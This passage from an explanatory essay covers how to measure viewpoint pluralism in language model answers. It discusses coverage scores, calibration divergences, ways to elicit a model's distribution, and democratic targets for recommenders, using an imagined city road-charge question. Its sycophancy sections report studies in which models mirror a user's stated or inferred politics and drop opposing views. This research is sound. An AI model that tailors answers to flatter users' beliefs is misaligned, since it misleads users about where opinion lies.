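2. Turn all the responses into embeddings and compress them, keeping at least 90% of the variation in the reference group.
3. For each reference response, measure the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference group. The median of these distances becomes the radius of a *neighbourhood* around every reference response.
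4. Calculate two scores:

LLM-Cov = (reference responses with a model response in their neighbourhood) / (all reference responses)

in-boundary rate = (model responses in at least one neighbourhood) / (all model responses)

These resemble coverage and validity but use neighbourhoods instead of labelled viewpoints. The comparison group shows what scores to expect from an equal number of human responses. The researchers repeated the random division 50 times and averaged the results. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

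| | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Cov, temperature 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| LLM-Cov, temperature 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LLM-Cov, both temperatures | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Same measure for the human comparison group | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| In-boundary rate, both temperatures | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same measure for the human comparison group | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

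The models stayed within the range of human responses slightly more often than people did, but covered only about half as much of that range. Raising the temperature increased coverage considerably but also produced a few more responses outside the range. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

The gap was widest for unusual responses. The researchers sorted the human responses into ten groups, from the most central in the embedding space to the most isolated. In the three most isolated groups, the best model for each task reached 15–27% of the responses, while the human comparison group reached 62–67%. Pooling responses from different models narrowed the gap only a little. For the rope task, 20,000 responses pooled across all the models and temperatures reached less of the reference group than 2,000 human responses did.

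The size of the gap depends on the radius. With a smaller radius, the models reached 21–36% as much as people did, and with a larger one, 60–70%. On average, the models reached less than people did at every radius the researchers tried, and also with two other embedding models. For fan fiction, some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the human texts came from a fan fiction website, while the models wrote complete stories from a short prompt.

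Yang and colleagues also tested whether the average distance between a model's responses predicts how much of the human range the model covers. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation was 0.69 for rope uses, 0.66 for unrelated words and 0.35 for fan fiction. Two other embedding models gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.89. Ten combinations are too few for precise estimates, but average distance seems to be only a rough guide to that coverage, even on tasks where stance hardly matters.

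None of this measures viewpoints, since a new use for a rope is not a position on a contested question. The models are also small by current standards. Responses in the same neighbourhood don't always have similar content either. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of responses. In the rope task, they judged 77% of the pairs that counted as a match to be clearly similar, compared with 23% of the others. In fan fiction, they judged that only 32% of the matching pairs clearly described the same kind of event.

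Applying the method to the road charge would also require a different embedding model. Yang and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, which did no better than guessing on Cao's harder test. A statement that the charge would help poor residents could fall in the neighbourhood of a human statement that it would hurt them, and a language model that argued only for the charge would then be scored as covering its opponents' arguments. With an embedding model that separated the two sides, the same method could identify residents' arguments that a language model never comes close to, including ones nobody had thought to list.

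## Does calibration measure distributional pluralism?

Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each viewpoint as often as people hold it. Coverage and distance scores can show that a model leaves out some of what people think, but they don't measure these proportions. Calibration seems the natural measure because it does compare proportions, although the result depends heavily on the formula used and on what counts as the model's output.

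### Steck's measure

Steck compares two distributions of film genres. The *target distribution*, p, gives each genre's share of the films a user has watched, and the *realised distribution*, q, gives each genre's share of the recommended list. A film with several genres counts partly towards each. Films can also be weighted, for example by how recently the user watched them or how near the top of the list they appear.

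The gap between the two is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the distributions are identical:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q̃), where q̃ = (1 − α)q + αp

The sum runs over the genres. If a list omits a genre that the user has watched, that genre's q is 0 and the plain divergence is infinite. Steck avoids this by *smoothing*, which mixes a little of the target distribution into the realised one. The target's weight, α, was 0.01 in Steck's experiments, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe that value as common in later work.

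For the viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, lists of ten score as follows.

| Romance films | Action films | Smoothed KL |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.028 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.134 |

Replacing one romance film with an action film raises the divergence slightly less than the reverse, because the measure favours more even lists. Removing the last action film raises it far more than removing either of the others. Steck considered both properties desirable because the aim was to keep a viewer's lesser interests from disappearing. The same argument could apply to minority viewpoints.

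"Calibration" has several other meanings in work on language models. Hu and colleagues use "miscalibration" for four problems: a model may fail to follow probabilities stated in the prompt, sound more or less confident than its accuracy justifies, produce too narrow a range of valid answers, or misjudge its own abilities. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy could still argue for V1 every time someone asks about the road charge.

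### X and Y under different divergences

Researchers also use two other measures to compare distributions. *Total variation* is the share of statements that would have to change viewpoint for the output to match the target:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

It needs no smoothing, because m is above 0 whenever p or q is. The next table compares the statements in each road-charge answer with the residents' shares. Lower scores are better.

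| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| Smoothed KL (α = 0.01) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 2.40 |

Z is the worst answer on every measure, but the order of X and Y depends on the formula. X is half as far from the city as Y by total variation, the two are almost tied by Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Y is much closer by smoothed KL.

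The reason is that X omits V4 and V5. Total variation treats an omission like any other error of the same size, so these two account for 0.075 of X's 0.15. In smoothed KL, an omitted viewpoint keeps only a hundredth of its target share, so it adds ln 100, or about 4.6, times that share. V4 and V5 together add 0.69, which is more than X's final score because the terms for the viewpoints that X overstates are negative. Y's largest error, giving V1 half its target share, adds only 0.27. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalizes omissions much less than smoothed KL does, adding about 0.35 times the omitted viewpoint's share.

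The smoothing weight therefore determines how heavily an omission is penalized. With a weight of 0.1, X scores 0.22 and Y scores 0.18. With a weight of 0.001, X scores 0.90 and Y only 0.22. The value of 0.01 comes from film recommendation, and there is no obvious reason it should suit public opinion. Steck also suggests the *Hellinger distance*, √(1 − Σ√(pq)), which needs no smoothing. It also ranks Y ahead, but only narrowly, with 0.24 for Y and 0.28 for X.

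Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that most recommender studies use KL, but that four little-known measures did better in a comparison of 57 on film data. That result is weak evidence about viewpoints, where the main question is how much worse it is to leave people out than to give them too little space. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting omissions separately. In their example, people choose three answers in the proportions 70, 20 and 10%, and a model gives them in the proportions 70, 30 and 0%. The total variation is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that 10% of people chose. It is probably clearest to report total variation with a list of the missing viewpoints, because readers can then decide how much the omissions matter.

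Researchers use different versions of the Jensen–Shannon score. The divergence between X and the city is 0.055 with natural logarithms and 0.080 with base-2 logarithms. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, is 0.24 or 0.28 respectively. Someone who compared scores from two papers without checking the version could mistake a difference in units for a difference between models.

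All these measures also treat viewpoints as unrelated categories. Replacing a V2 statement with a V4 statement, which also opposes the charge, changes the shares just as much as replacing it with a V1 statement. For survey answers on a scale, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", researchers can use the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far the shares have to move along the scale. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported it alongside the Jensen–Shannon distance and reached the same conclusions with both. The five road-charge viewpoints don't lie on a single scale, so someone would have to decide how far apart each pair is before using the earth mover's distance.

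### One answer or many?

The scores for X, Y and Z describe single answers, but distributional pluralism is a property of repeated answers. Scoring answers separately can give a very different result from scoring them together. The table gives the total variation for four imaginary models, calculated first by scoring each answer and averaging, then by pooling the statements from all the answers.

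| Imaginary model | Average of separate answers | All answers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for one viewpoint, chosen at random in the residents' proportions | 0.715 | 0 |
| Always gives the same 20 statements: 8 for V1, 6 for V2, 3 for V3, 2 for V4 and 1 for V5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives X | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always gives Y | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The random model fits the definition of distributional pluralism exactly, yet each of its answers looks badly miscalibrated. Steck scores each user's list separately and averages over users, which corresponds to the middle column. That makes sense for films, because one person can enjoy both romance and action. But most residents hold only one of the five viewpoints, so a model that gives each viewpoint as often as residents hold it doesn't need to mix them in one reply.

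Scoring the statements in a single answer tests whether the answer gives each viewpoint space in proportion to its support. This may be useful because it would catch the false balance in Y, but it is closer to a stricter form of Overton pluralism than to distributional pluralism. It also penalizes short answers, since an answer with six statements has a total variation distance of at least about 0.12 from this city's distribution, and an exact match takes at least 20 statements.

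Pooling the statements creates a different problem, because the random model and the model with 20 fixed statements both score 0. No resident would reply like the second model, so it is at least doubtful that it satisfies the definition. To tell the two models apart, one can label each whole answer with the viewpoint it argues for, or as taking no side, and compare those labels with the survey.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build something like the random model. Developers usually train a model with one *reward function*, a rule that scores answers by how much people like them. Halpern and colleagues learn several, train a separate model on each, and give each a weight. A developer can then use the weights to pick a model at random for each request, in which case the population's diversity appears only over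 many requests.

A set of reward functions is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer X to Y, functions with 70% of the weight should score X higher. A small set is provably enough for an approximate match, however many people there are. But pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee the right share for each viewpoint, because many mixtures of opinion can produce the same pairwise preferences.

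### When is a proportional list the best list?

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, give a reason for matching recommendations to a person's history, based on how people use a list. In their model, a viewer wants only one genre on a given evening, and the recommender picks films using only the probability of each genre. Films in the wrong genre are worth nothing to the viewer, while those in the right genre vary in value, and the recommender can't predict which are best.

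Suppose Steck's viewer wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and the values follow an exponential distribution, in which very good films are rare but have no upper limit. If the viewer watches everything on the list, the best list is the one with the highest total value, which contains only romance. If the viewer watches just the best film on the list, then the expected value of the best of a films grows roughly like ln a. With a₁ romance films and a₂ action films, the recommender should maximise:

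0.7 ln a₁ + 0.3 ln a₂

The maximum is where one more film of either genre would add the same amount, so 0.7/a₁ = 0.3/a₂. For a list of ten, this gives seven romance films and three action films, which is Steck's calibrated list. If a film in the right genre is worth 1 on average, the best film on this list has an expected value of 2.37, compared with 2.05 for ten romance films.

Other assumptions about the films' values give other proportions. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each genre should appear in proportion to the square root of its probability. For the road charge, the shares would then be about 30, 26, 18, 15 and 11%, instead of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. If each film has one of a few fixed values, the shares become equal as the list grows. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, the most likely genre should get more than its proportional share. Proportional lists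 are therefore optimal only in a particular case, even for films.

The assumption about consumption fits answers rather badly, because a reader usually reads the whole answer, whereas a viewer picks one film and ignores the others. In the version of the model where people use everything, the best answer would be Z, because the model gives no value to anything outside the preferred type. That is the wrong way to value an answer meant to tell people about views they don't hold. A reader who wants to know which viewpoints exist may need only one clear statement of each, in which case Y is best.

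The film assumption is more plausible when a resident already holds a viewpoint and wants the best argument for it, but the chatbot doesn't know which viewpoint that is. Even then, the ideal proportions depend on how much the arguments vary in quality. The result for films therefore doesn't justify matching a population's proportions. That requires a reason to represent the population, and which population to represent is a separate question.

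### Calibration in book reviews

The book-review study by Majer and colleagues is one of the few to test proportions in free text over repeated answers. It used 100 books, 20 from each of five genres. The researchers used 1,000 human reviews per book to define the sentence clusters and set aside 500 more for comparison. Five models wrote 100 reviews of each book in three ways: with an ordinary prompt, with more randomness, and with a different invented person for each review. The study used coverage of the clusters to measure Overton pluralism and the Jensen–Shannon score between the clusters' shares to measure distributional pluralism.

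Gemini 2.5 covered nearly every cluster when prompted with invented people, and it also had the best (lowest) Jensen–Shannon score, 0.11. Under the ordinary prompt, a small version of GPT-4.1 covered only 41% and scored 0.33. But better coverage didn't always mean better proportions. OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model, covered 84% of the clusters when given more randomness, and Gemini covered 72% under the ordinary prompt, but their scores were nearly the same (0.21 and 0.22). Majer and colleagues found that rarer subjects remained underrepresented even when a model mentioned them.

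The 0.11 is hard to interpret. Majer and colleagues call it a divergence, but they label a later set of results as squared values, so it may be a distance. If so, the divergence is only about 0.01. They also don't report this score for the held-out human reviews, so readers can't tell how much difference to expect between two groups of people.

The clusters contain sentences pooled from all the reviews, so the score could be low even if every review discussed the same subjects in the same proportions. This probably happened to some extent, because Gemini's reviews covered only about a third of the five broad groups of whole reviews, while the held-out human reviews covered nearly all of them.

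The Jensen–Shannon score for these groups was still low, at 0.075 (squared). The human reviews were unevenly spread among the groups, so Gemini probably missed mostly small ones. The measure penalises such omissions lightly, as it does when X omits V4 and V5.

Star ratings are a simpler example of similar averages hiding different distributions. With invented people, the small GPT-4.1 gave an average rating of 3.48, close to the human average of 3.52. But its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.30 for people, so it gave far fewer very good and very bad ratings.

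### How can one find out a model's distribution?

Sampling many free-text answers and labelling them is expensive, so most researchers use multiple-choice questions and look for a shortcut. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three shortcuts: reading off the probability the model gives each option letter as its next word, asking the model to write a sequence of 30 answers as if it were sampling from a group, and asking it to state the percentages directly.

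The models had to imitate groups such as Republicans, women or the people of a particular country when answering political questions, international surveys and a new set of questions about which books people would read. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the groups' real answers.

| Model | Option probabilities | Sequence of 30 | Stated percentages |
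|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, so GPT-4 does much better or much worse than an even guess, depending on the method. The option probabilities understated how accurately the models could represent people's opinions. Meister and colleagues found the same gap with a biased coin. When the prompt gave the probability of heads, the models could state the right percentage, but their probabilities for "H" and "T" were badly off.

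These models are old, but more recent work finds similar gaps. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares stated percentages with repeated simulations of individual people on nine tasks, and reports that the stated percentages tend to be more accurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeatedly asking for one destination from some 300 airports gave almost no variety, even at a higher temperature, while asking for probabilities gave a wide spread.

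The most accurate method may not be the right one, though. A model might correctly state the share of residents who hold each viewpoint but argue for V1 every time. This would show knowledge of the disagreement, but not distributional pluralism.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as typical members of 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option the model was most likely to choose. Stated percentages matched people's answers better overall than choice probabilities did, mainly because the stated percentages were more spread out. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer.

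Spread-out percentages can also produce a good score by accident. When one of the models, OLMo 3.1, stated percentages without being told which country to imitate, its answers matched Mongolia's better than they matched those of 64 other places, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that opinion in Mongolia was divided almost evenly among the options, so any fairly even set of percentages would match it. Studies should therefore report the score for equal shares as a baseline. For the road charge, that score is 0.30, the same as for Y.

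Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the model's most likely choice stays on top. Across six models and three sets of surveys, this raised agreement about the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture may be useful for predicting surveys, but it is calculated after the fact, and users will not get answers drawn from it unless a developer builds that step into the system.

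Accuracy for individuals is also a poor guide to accuracy for the distribution. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the overall distribution less accurate. The reason is the same as in Steck's film example. A model that guesses V1 for every resident is right 40% of the time, while one that guesses each view in proportion to how many residents hold it is right only 28.5%.

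For free text, sampling whole answers and labelling their viewpoints remains the most direct test. Researchers should use the same temperature and instructions as the product they want to describe. If a product always picks the most likely next word, it may give everyone the same answer, regardless of its option probabilities.

### Sampling error and hidden subgroups

Even a model that matches the true distribution will seem to deviate from it in a small sample. Meister and colleagues calculated that, in their data, 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. The table gives the expected total variation for the road charge when the sample comes from the right distribution.

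| Answers or residents sampled | Expected total variation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

With 30 answers, a model that matched the city exactly would score nearly as badly as X. Sampling error also affects the survey that supplies the target. If 100 residents took part, the true support for V5 could easily be 2% or 9% instead of 5%, and smoothed KL is especially sensitive to small shares. Wu and Bodhwani add that question wording, option order and survey date can change the target. A difference between two models that is smaller than these errors is weak evidence that one matches the city better.

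A perfect match for the whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, which could be a city's bus passengers and drivers. Suppose 80% of bus passengers and 20% of drivers support a charge, but a model answering on behalf of each group reverses the figures. Overall support is 50% both in the city and in the model's answers, so the total variation is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. This can happen only if the model's answers depend on which group it is imitating or talking to. But chatbots often have clues about who is asking, so a developer can't rule out these errors by checking the overall figures.

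*Demographic Pluralism* describes a method that predicts the opinions of many demographic groups in a country and combines them into a national distribution. In tests on 28,763 pairs of countries and questions, giving every group equal weight matched national opinion slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with weights based on size. Weighting by size should have worked best if the group predictions and size estimates were accurate. Errors tended to be larger for groups with more weight. The difference is small and the group sizes were rough estimates, but the result suggests that a method can match national opinion fairly well even when its predictions for some groups are poor.

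Checking each group separately would fix this, but it requires many more people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes choosing respondents by question and group for this reason, with about 100 people per question. If 100 residents in five equal groups answered the road-charge question, each group would have only 20 people. Even a model that represented every group perfectly would have an expected total variation distance of about 0.16 from each group's survey results.

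## Whose views should set the target?

Every calibration score compares an output with a target. For the road charge, the target so far has been the opinions of the city's residents, but recommenders usually calibrate to the user's own history. On a contested question, calibrating to that history gives the best score to an answer that repeats what the user already thinks.

### Calibrating to the user

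If a chatbot has learned from earlier conversations that a resident holds V1, the target is 100% V1. Z matches it exactly, with a total variation of 0. X is at 0.50, and Y, the only answer with all five viewpoints, is furthest from the target at 0.80.

Pooling the answers given to all users would hide the problem, because a model that agrees with every user matches the city's mix of views perfectly overall. To detect such a model, a tester has to ask the same question while posing as different users. If the tester asks many times as a supporter of V1 and then many times as a supporter of V2, the total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 1 for this model. The distance is 0 for a model that always gives Y, and close to 0 for one that picks viewpoints at random in the residents' proportions.

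Researchers call excessive agreement with the user *sycophancy*. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied it in 38 US college students who used a chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks, about 90 queries each. The researchers then generated political explanations with and without each student's history and asked the students how well each one reflected their views. Explanations moved towards a student's politics only when the model could work out what those politics were. In those cases, the history raised the rating by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The sample is small and this part covered only two models, but the result raises a problem for borrowing user calibration from recommenders, because knowing the user better makes a film recommender more useful but made these explanations more one-sided.

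Other work suggests that the effect depends on the situation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personal information generally made them more emotionally validating, but its effect on whether they adopted the user's beliefs varied with the context. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) covered 38 topics and found that, when users asked directly, models were sycophantic on 5.3% to 78.9% of them, depending on the model. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figure rose from 34.2% when users asked directly to 94.7% when they argued for a position.

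A model that contradicted everybody would be no better than a sycophantic one. For some kinds of advice, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore expects a model to endorse what users did as often as human respondents do. When two people give opposite accounts of the same quarrel, the model should side with only one of them, and the tests penalise siding with both or against both. Using human respondents as the target replaces the user's view with a population's, so someone still has to choose the population.

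### Coverage when the user states a belief

Mirroring could affect an answer's tone without removing any viewpoints. Mundada and colleagues tested whether viewpoints disappear. Their framework, PluralEval, takes its reference set from clusters of opinions in Reddit comments. The threads, a collection called WildSCOPE, come from AskPolitics, AskEconomics and "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The main experiment works as follows:

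1. Select threads with enough contradictory viewpoints for a loss of opposing views to show.
2. Ask a model to list a set number of different opinions, such as ten, in a single reply.
3. Make the same request with a statement of the user's own belief added.
4. Have a judge decide which viewpoints in the reference set each reply entails, and compare the *recall* of the two replies. Recall is another name for coverage.

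Coverage fell when the prompt revealed a belief, and the models mainly left out views that opposed it. For example, if a supporter of the road charge received only V1, V3 and V5, coverage would fall from 1.00 to 0.60.

This is a particularly clear failure because the user asked what opinions other people hold, and the user's own belief doesn't change the correct list. But most people ask a question without requesting ten opinions, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in ordinary answers.

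A stated belief also made the models worse at judging which views were popular. Mundada and colleagues showed them two viewpoints from a thread, asked which had more support, and scored the answers against Reddit votes. After a reviewer worried that some pairs might differ by a single vote, the researchers reported average gaps of 65 to 144 votes, depending on the forum, and ran a new test on random pairs from the personal-conflict threads that were at least 10 votes apart. GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% with one. The drop is modest, but it suggests that telling a model to report each viewpoint's support would not fully protect an answer from sycophancy.

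One reviewer objected that PluralEval mostly records whether a viewpoint is present, so a viewpoint found in a few comments can count as much as a very popular one. Mundada and colleagues replied that language researchers usually define Overton pluralism without weights, that their popularity tests do account for prevalence, and that they had left exact proportions to future work. They are right about the definition, but their popularity figures are rough because every opinion in a comment gets the comment's whole score. If a popular comment in favour of the charge also suggested closing the centre to cars, V5 would get as many votes from it as V1.

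The same reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically skewed. The researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform, and noted that PluralEval could use other sources. The skew matters more for the level of coverage than for the fall in it, because both replies are compared with the same reference set. But the test can't detect the loss of a view that Reddit users rarely express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected broader data for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, recording the preferences of 15,000 people, with representative samples in five countries.

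Another reviewer asked how reliable the judge was. It agreed with human raters 80% of the time, and most of its errors were the overly generous matches mentioned earlier. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. In the comparison with and without a belief, leniency may hide part of the fall, since the judge could count a weakened version of an opposing view as a match.

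The experiment doesn't show what causes the effect. A reviewer suggested testing models before and after alignment, but the researchers left that for later. *ELEPHANT* (2025) gives some reason to suspect alignment. It found that preference datasets, which record which answers people prefer, reward social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that today's assistants fail mainly through sycophancy rather than insufficient coverage. The two are hard to separate if assistants cover fewer viewpoints when a user reveals a belief. Sycophancy also can't explain all the gaps in coverage, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models represented only about two-fifths of viewpoints in answers that were not tailored to any participant.

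### When is it right to match the user?

A shopkeeper who asks for help with a letter opposing the charge wants the case for V4, and a model that kept adding the case for V1 wouldn't be doing what the shopkeeper asked. A model that argues for the view the user chooses shows steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues defend this kind of pluralism by arguing that a model that can't be steered is of little use to people who don't share its default values.

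Matching is legitimate here because the user requested a perspective. If the same shopkeeper asks "Should the city charge drivers to enter its centre?", they haven't requested one, and the system can at most infer it. Even "I'm against the charge. What do other people think?" states a belief without asking the model to adopt it. Inferring a view from someone's occupation also risks stereotyping, because many shopkeepers may support the charge. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* examines the related risk that aligning a model with a group may make it sycophantic.

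A good steerability score therefore doesn't show how a model should answer by default. In a draft framework for testing pluralism, the Collective Intelligence Project separates a model's ability to voice different perspectives from the policy for when it should do so, and leaves that policy to developers and users. Wu and Bodhwani likewise treat personalisation as a related but separate field, because accurately predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

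A chatbot can still adapt its vocabulary and level of detail to the user. A bus driver and a transport economist may need different explanations, but both can read about all five viewpoints.

### Four models of democracy

News organisations have faced the same choice for longer, because a recommender that gives readers what they click on may leave out what they need to know as citizens. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what one thinks democracy requires. Helberger describes three theories of democracy in detail and a fourth, the critical model, briefly. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) turn all four into targets for recommenders.

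In the *liberal* model, citizens decide for themselves what to read. They have a right to choose celebrity news and cat videos, provided they know enough to vote. A recommender may calibrate to the user, but it must not manipulate people or deliberately exclude an opinion.

In the *participatory* model, citizens should take an active part in public life. They need to know about the significant interests in society, including ones they would not have looked for. A recommender may nudge someone who reads only sport towards politics.

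In the *deliberative* model, people form their opinions by comparing reasons, so they need to see challenging views presented equally and calmly. The *critical* model is based on the objection that calm, equal debate can hide inequalities of power. Under this model, recommenders should draw attention to marginalised people, using emotional or provocative language if necessary.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues define five metrics and give each model a different set of desired values. A dash means that they set no value.

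| Model | Match to user's topics | Match to user's style | Difference between users | Emotion | Shares of opinions | Minority voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | High | High | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Low | High | Low | Medium | As in society | Medium |
| Deliberative | – | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | – | High | Inverted | High |

The step from theory to target is less certain than the table suggests. Vrijenhoek and colleagues assign proportional shares to the participatory model. Helberger says that model values equality and tolerance instead of proportionality, and that a liberal recommender is the one that could logically give popular ideas more prominence. Someone who accepts the participatory model could therefore defend either X or Y. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* adds that research on news recommenders has drawn on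 too few theories and mostly ignored *agonism*, a strand of democratic theory that the article contrasts with seeking rational ways to resolve political conflict.

### Can a written answer supply the data?

| Metric | What it measures in news | What it needs | Can one answer supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How closely recommendations match what the user has read | Labels for topic and complexity, and the user's history | Only the labels |
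| Fragmentation | How little the stories shown to different users overlap | Recommendations to many users, grouped by story | No |
| Activation | How emotional the recommended articles are compared with those available | Sentiment scores and a pool of articles | Only the scores |
| Representation | How closely the shares of opinions match a target | Opinion labels and a target distribution | Only the labels |
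| Alternative voices | How often people from minority groups appear compared with everyone else | The identity of the people mentioned, and the same for the pool | Rarely |

*Calibration* extends Steck's measure from topics to style and complexity. This extension is the most useful part for language model answers because it lets a developer match a reader's vocabulary without matching the reader's politics.

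*Fragmentation* needs a new definition for chatbots. In news, it measures whether people hear about the same events, but chatbot users choose their own topics. One could measure how often two people who ask the same question get different viewpoints. The result is 71.5% both for a model that agrees with everyone and for one that picks viewpoints at random in the residents' proportions. This measure distinguishes the two models only when it compares residents who share a viewpoint. Among supporters of V1, the agreeable model gives everyone the same view, while the random one still gives two people different views 71.5% of the time.

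*Activation* is half the difference between the average strength of sentiment in the recommended articles and in the pool. An answer has no pool, but residents' comments could serve as one. If the comments averaged 0.6 and the answer 0.2, activation would be −0.2. A model that summarises every viewpoint in the same mild tone would please a deliberative democrat, but a critical democrat could object that it removes the anger from V2.

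*Representation* carries over best. It applies the divergence used for calibration to opinions, comparing those in news recommendations with those in the pool of available articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may be biased, so a recommender could score perfectly by reproducing a newspaper's slant. A survey of residents would be a better target. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also say that the full range of opinions need only appear across all recommendations, not in each one. That is reasonable for people who read the news every day, but less so for someone who asks about the road charge once.

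*Alternative voices* is the hardest to apply, because it concerns who is speaking:

alternative voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

q⁺ and p⁺ count mentions of people from minority groups in the recommendations and in the pool, and q⁻ and p⁻ are the same counts for everyone else. If the pool mentions 20 people from minority groups and 80 others, and an answer mentions two people from minority groups and three others, the score is about 2.7. But most statements in an answer have no speaker. For example, "It would fall hardest on people with little money" mentions poor people but isn't attributed to any of them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues raise the same problem for news, where an article may mention minorities only from someone else's perspective. They also warn that software that infers people's gender or ethnicity can misclassify and exclude them.

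Researchers often replace the missing data with something easier to collect. *D-RDW* (2025) measures representation by political party. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses news frames to measure both representation and alternative voices. It calculates alternative voices by comparing an article's frames with those in the user's history, which shows whether readers get an unfamiliar angle but not whether they hear from a minority group. Two studies can therefore both report "alternative voices" but measure quite different things.

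### Proportional, equal or minority-favouring?

The table applies the three representation targets to the road-charge answers. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say only that the critical model inverts the distribution, so the table makes each viewpoint's share proportional to one divided by its support. This gives V1 to V5 target shares of about 6, 8, 16, 24 and 47%. The table reports total variation from each target, so lower is better.

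| Target | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of a user who holds V1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The view of a user who holds V5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to residents' support | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Equal shares | 0.43 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Minority-favouring | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

X scores best only under the proportional target. Y scores best under the equal and minority-favouring targets, and Z scores best only for someone who already agrees with it. Simply reversing the shares, so that V1 gets 5% and V5 gets 40%, hardly changes the minority-favouring scores for X and Y.

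The proportional target shows readers roughly where opinion lies, but it leaves little room to explain unfamiliar views, which may need the most explanation. Equal shares leave room for every argument, but a position gets more space if researchers divide it into more viewpoints. If they split one of five viewpoints into two, its share of the answer would rise from a fifth to a third.

The minority-favouring target is the least convincing, because an unpopular opinion is not necessarily the opinion of a marginalised group. The 5% who want to close the centre to cars might be well-paid people who live within walking distance of work. V2, which is about people with little money, has 30% support and so would get only 8% of the space. The formula also gives too much space to very rare views. If one resident in a thousand held a sixth viewpoint, it would take up about 96% of the answer. A critical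 democrat would do better to identify the people whom public debate neglects and check whether the answer includes their arguments.

### False balance and what counts as reasonable

Y gives each argument equal space, which invites the objection of false balance. Adding percentages would also show how opinion divides, in line with Sorensen and colleagues' advice to state each position's support or certainty. This is probably the best default for a reader who asks an open question, although it makes the answer longer.

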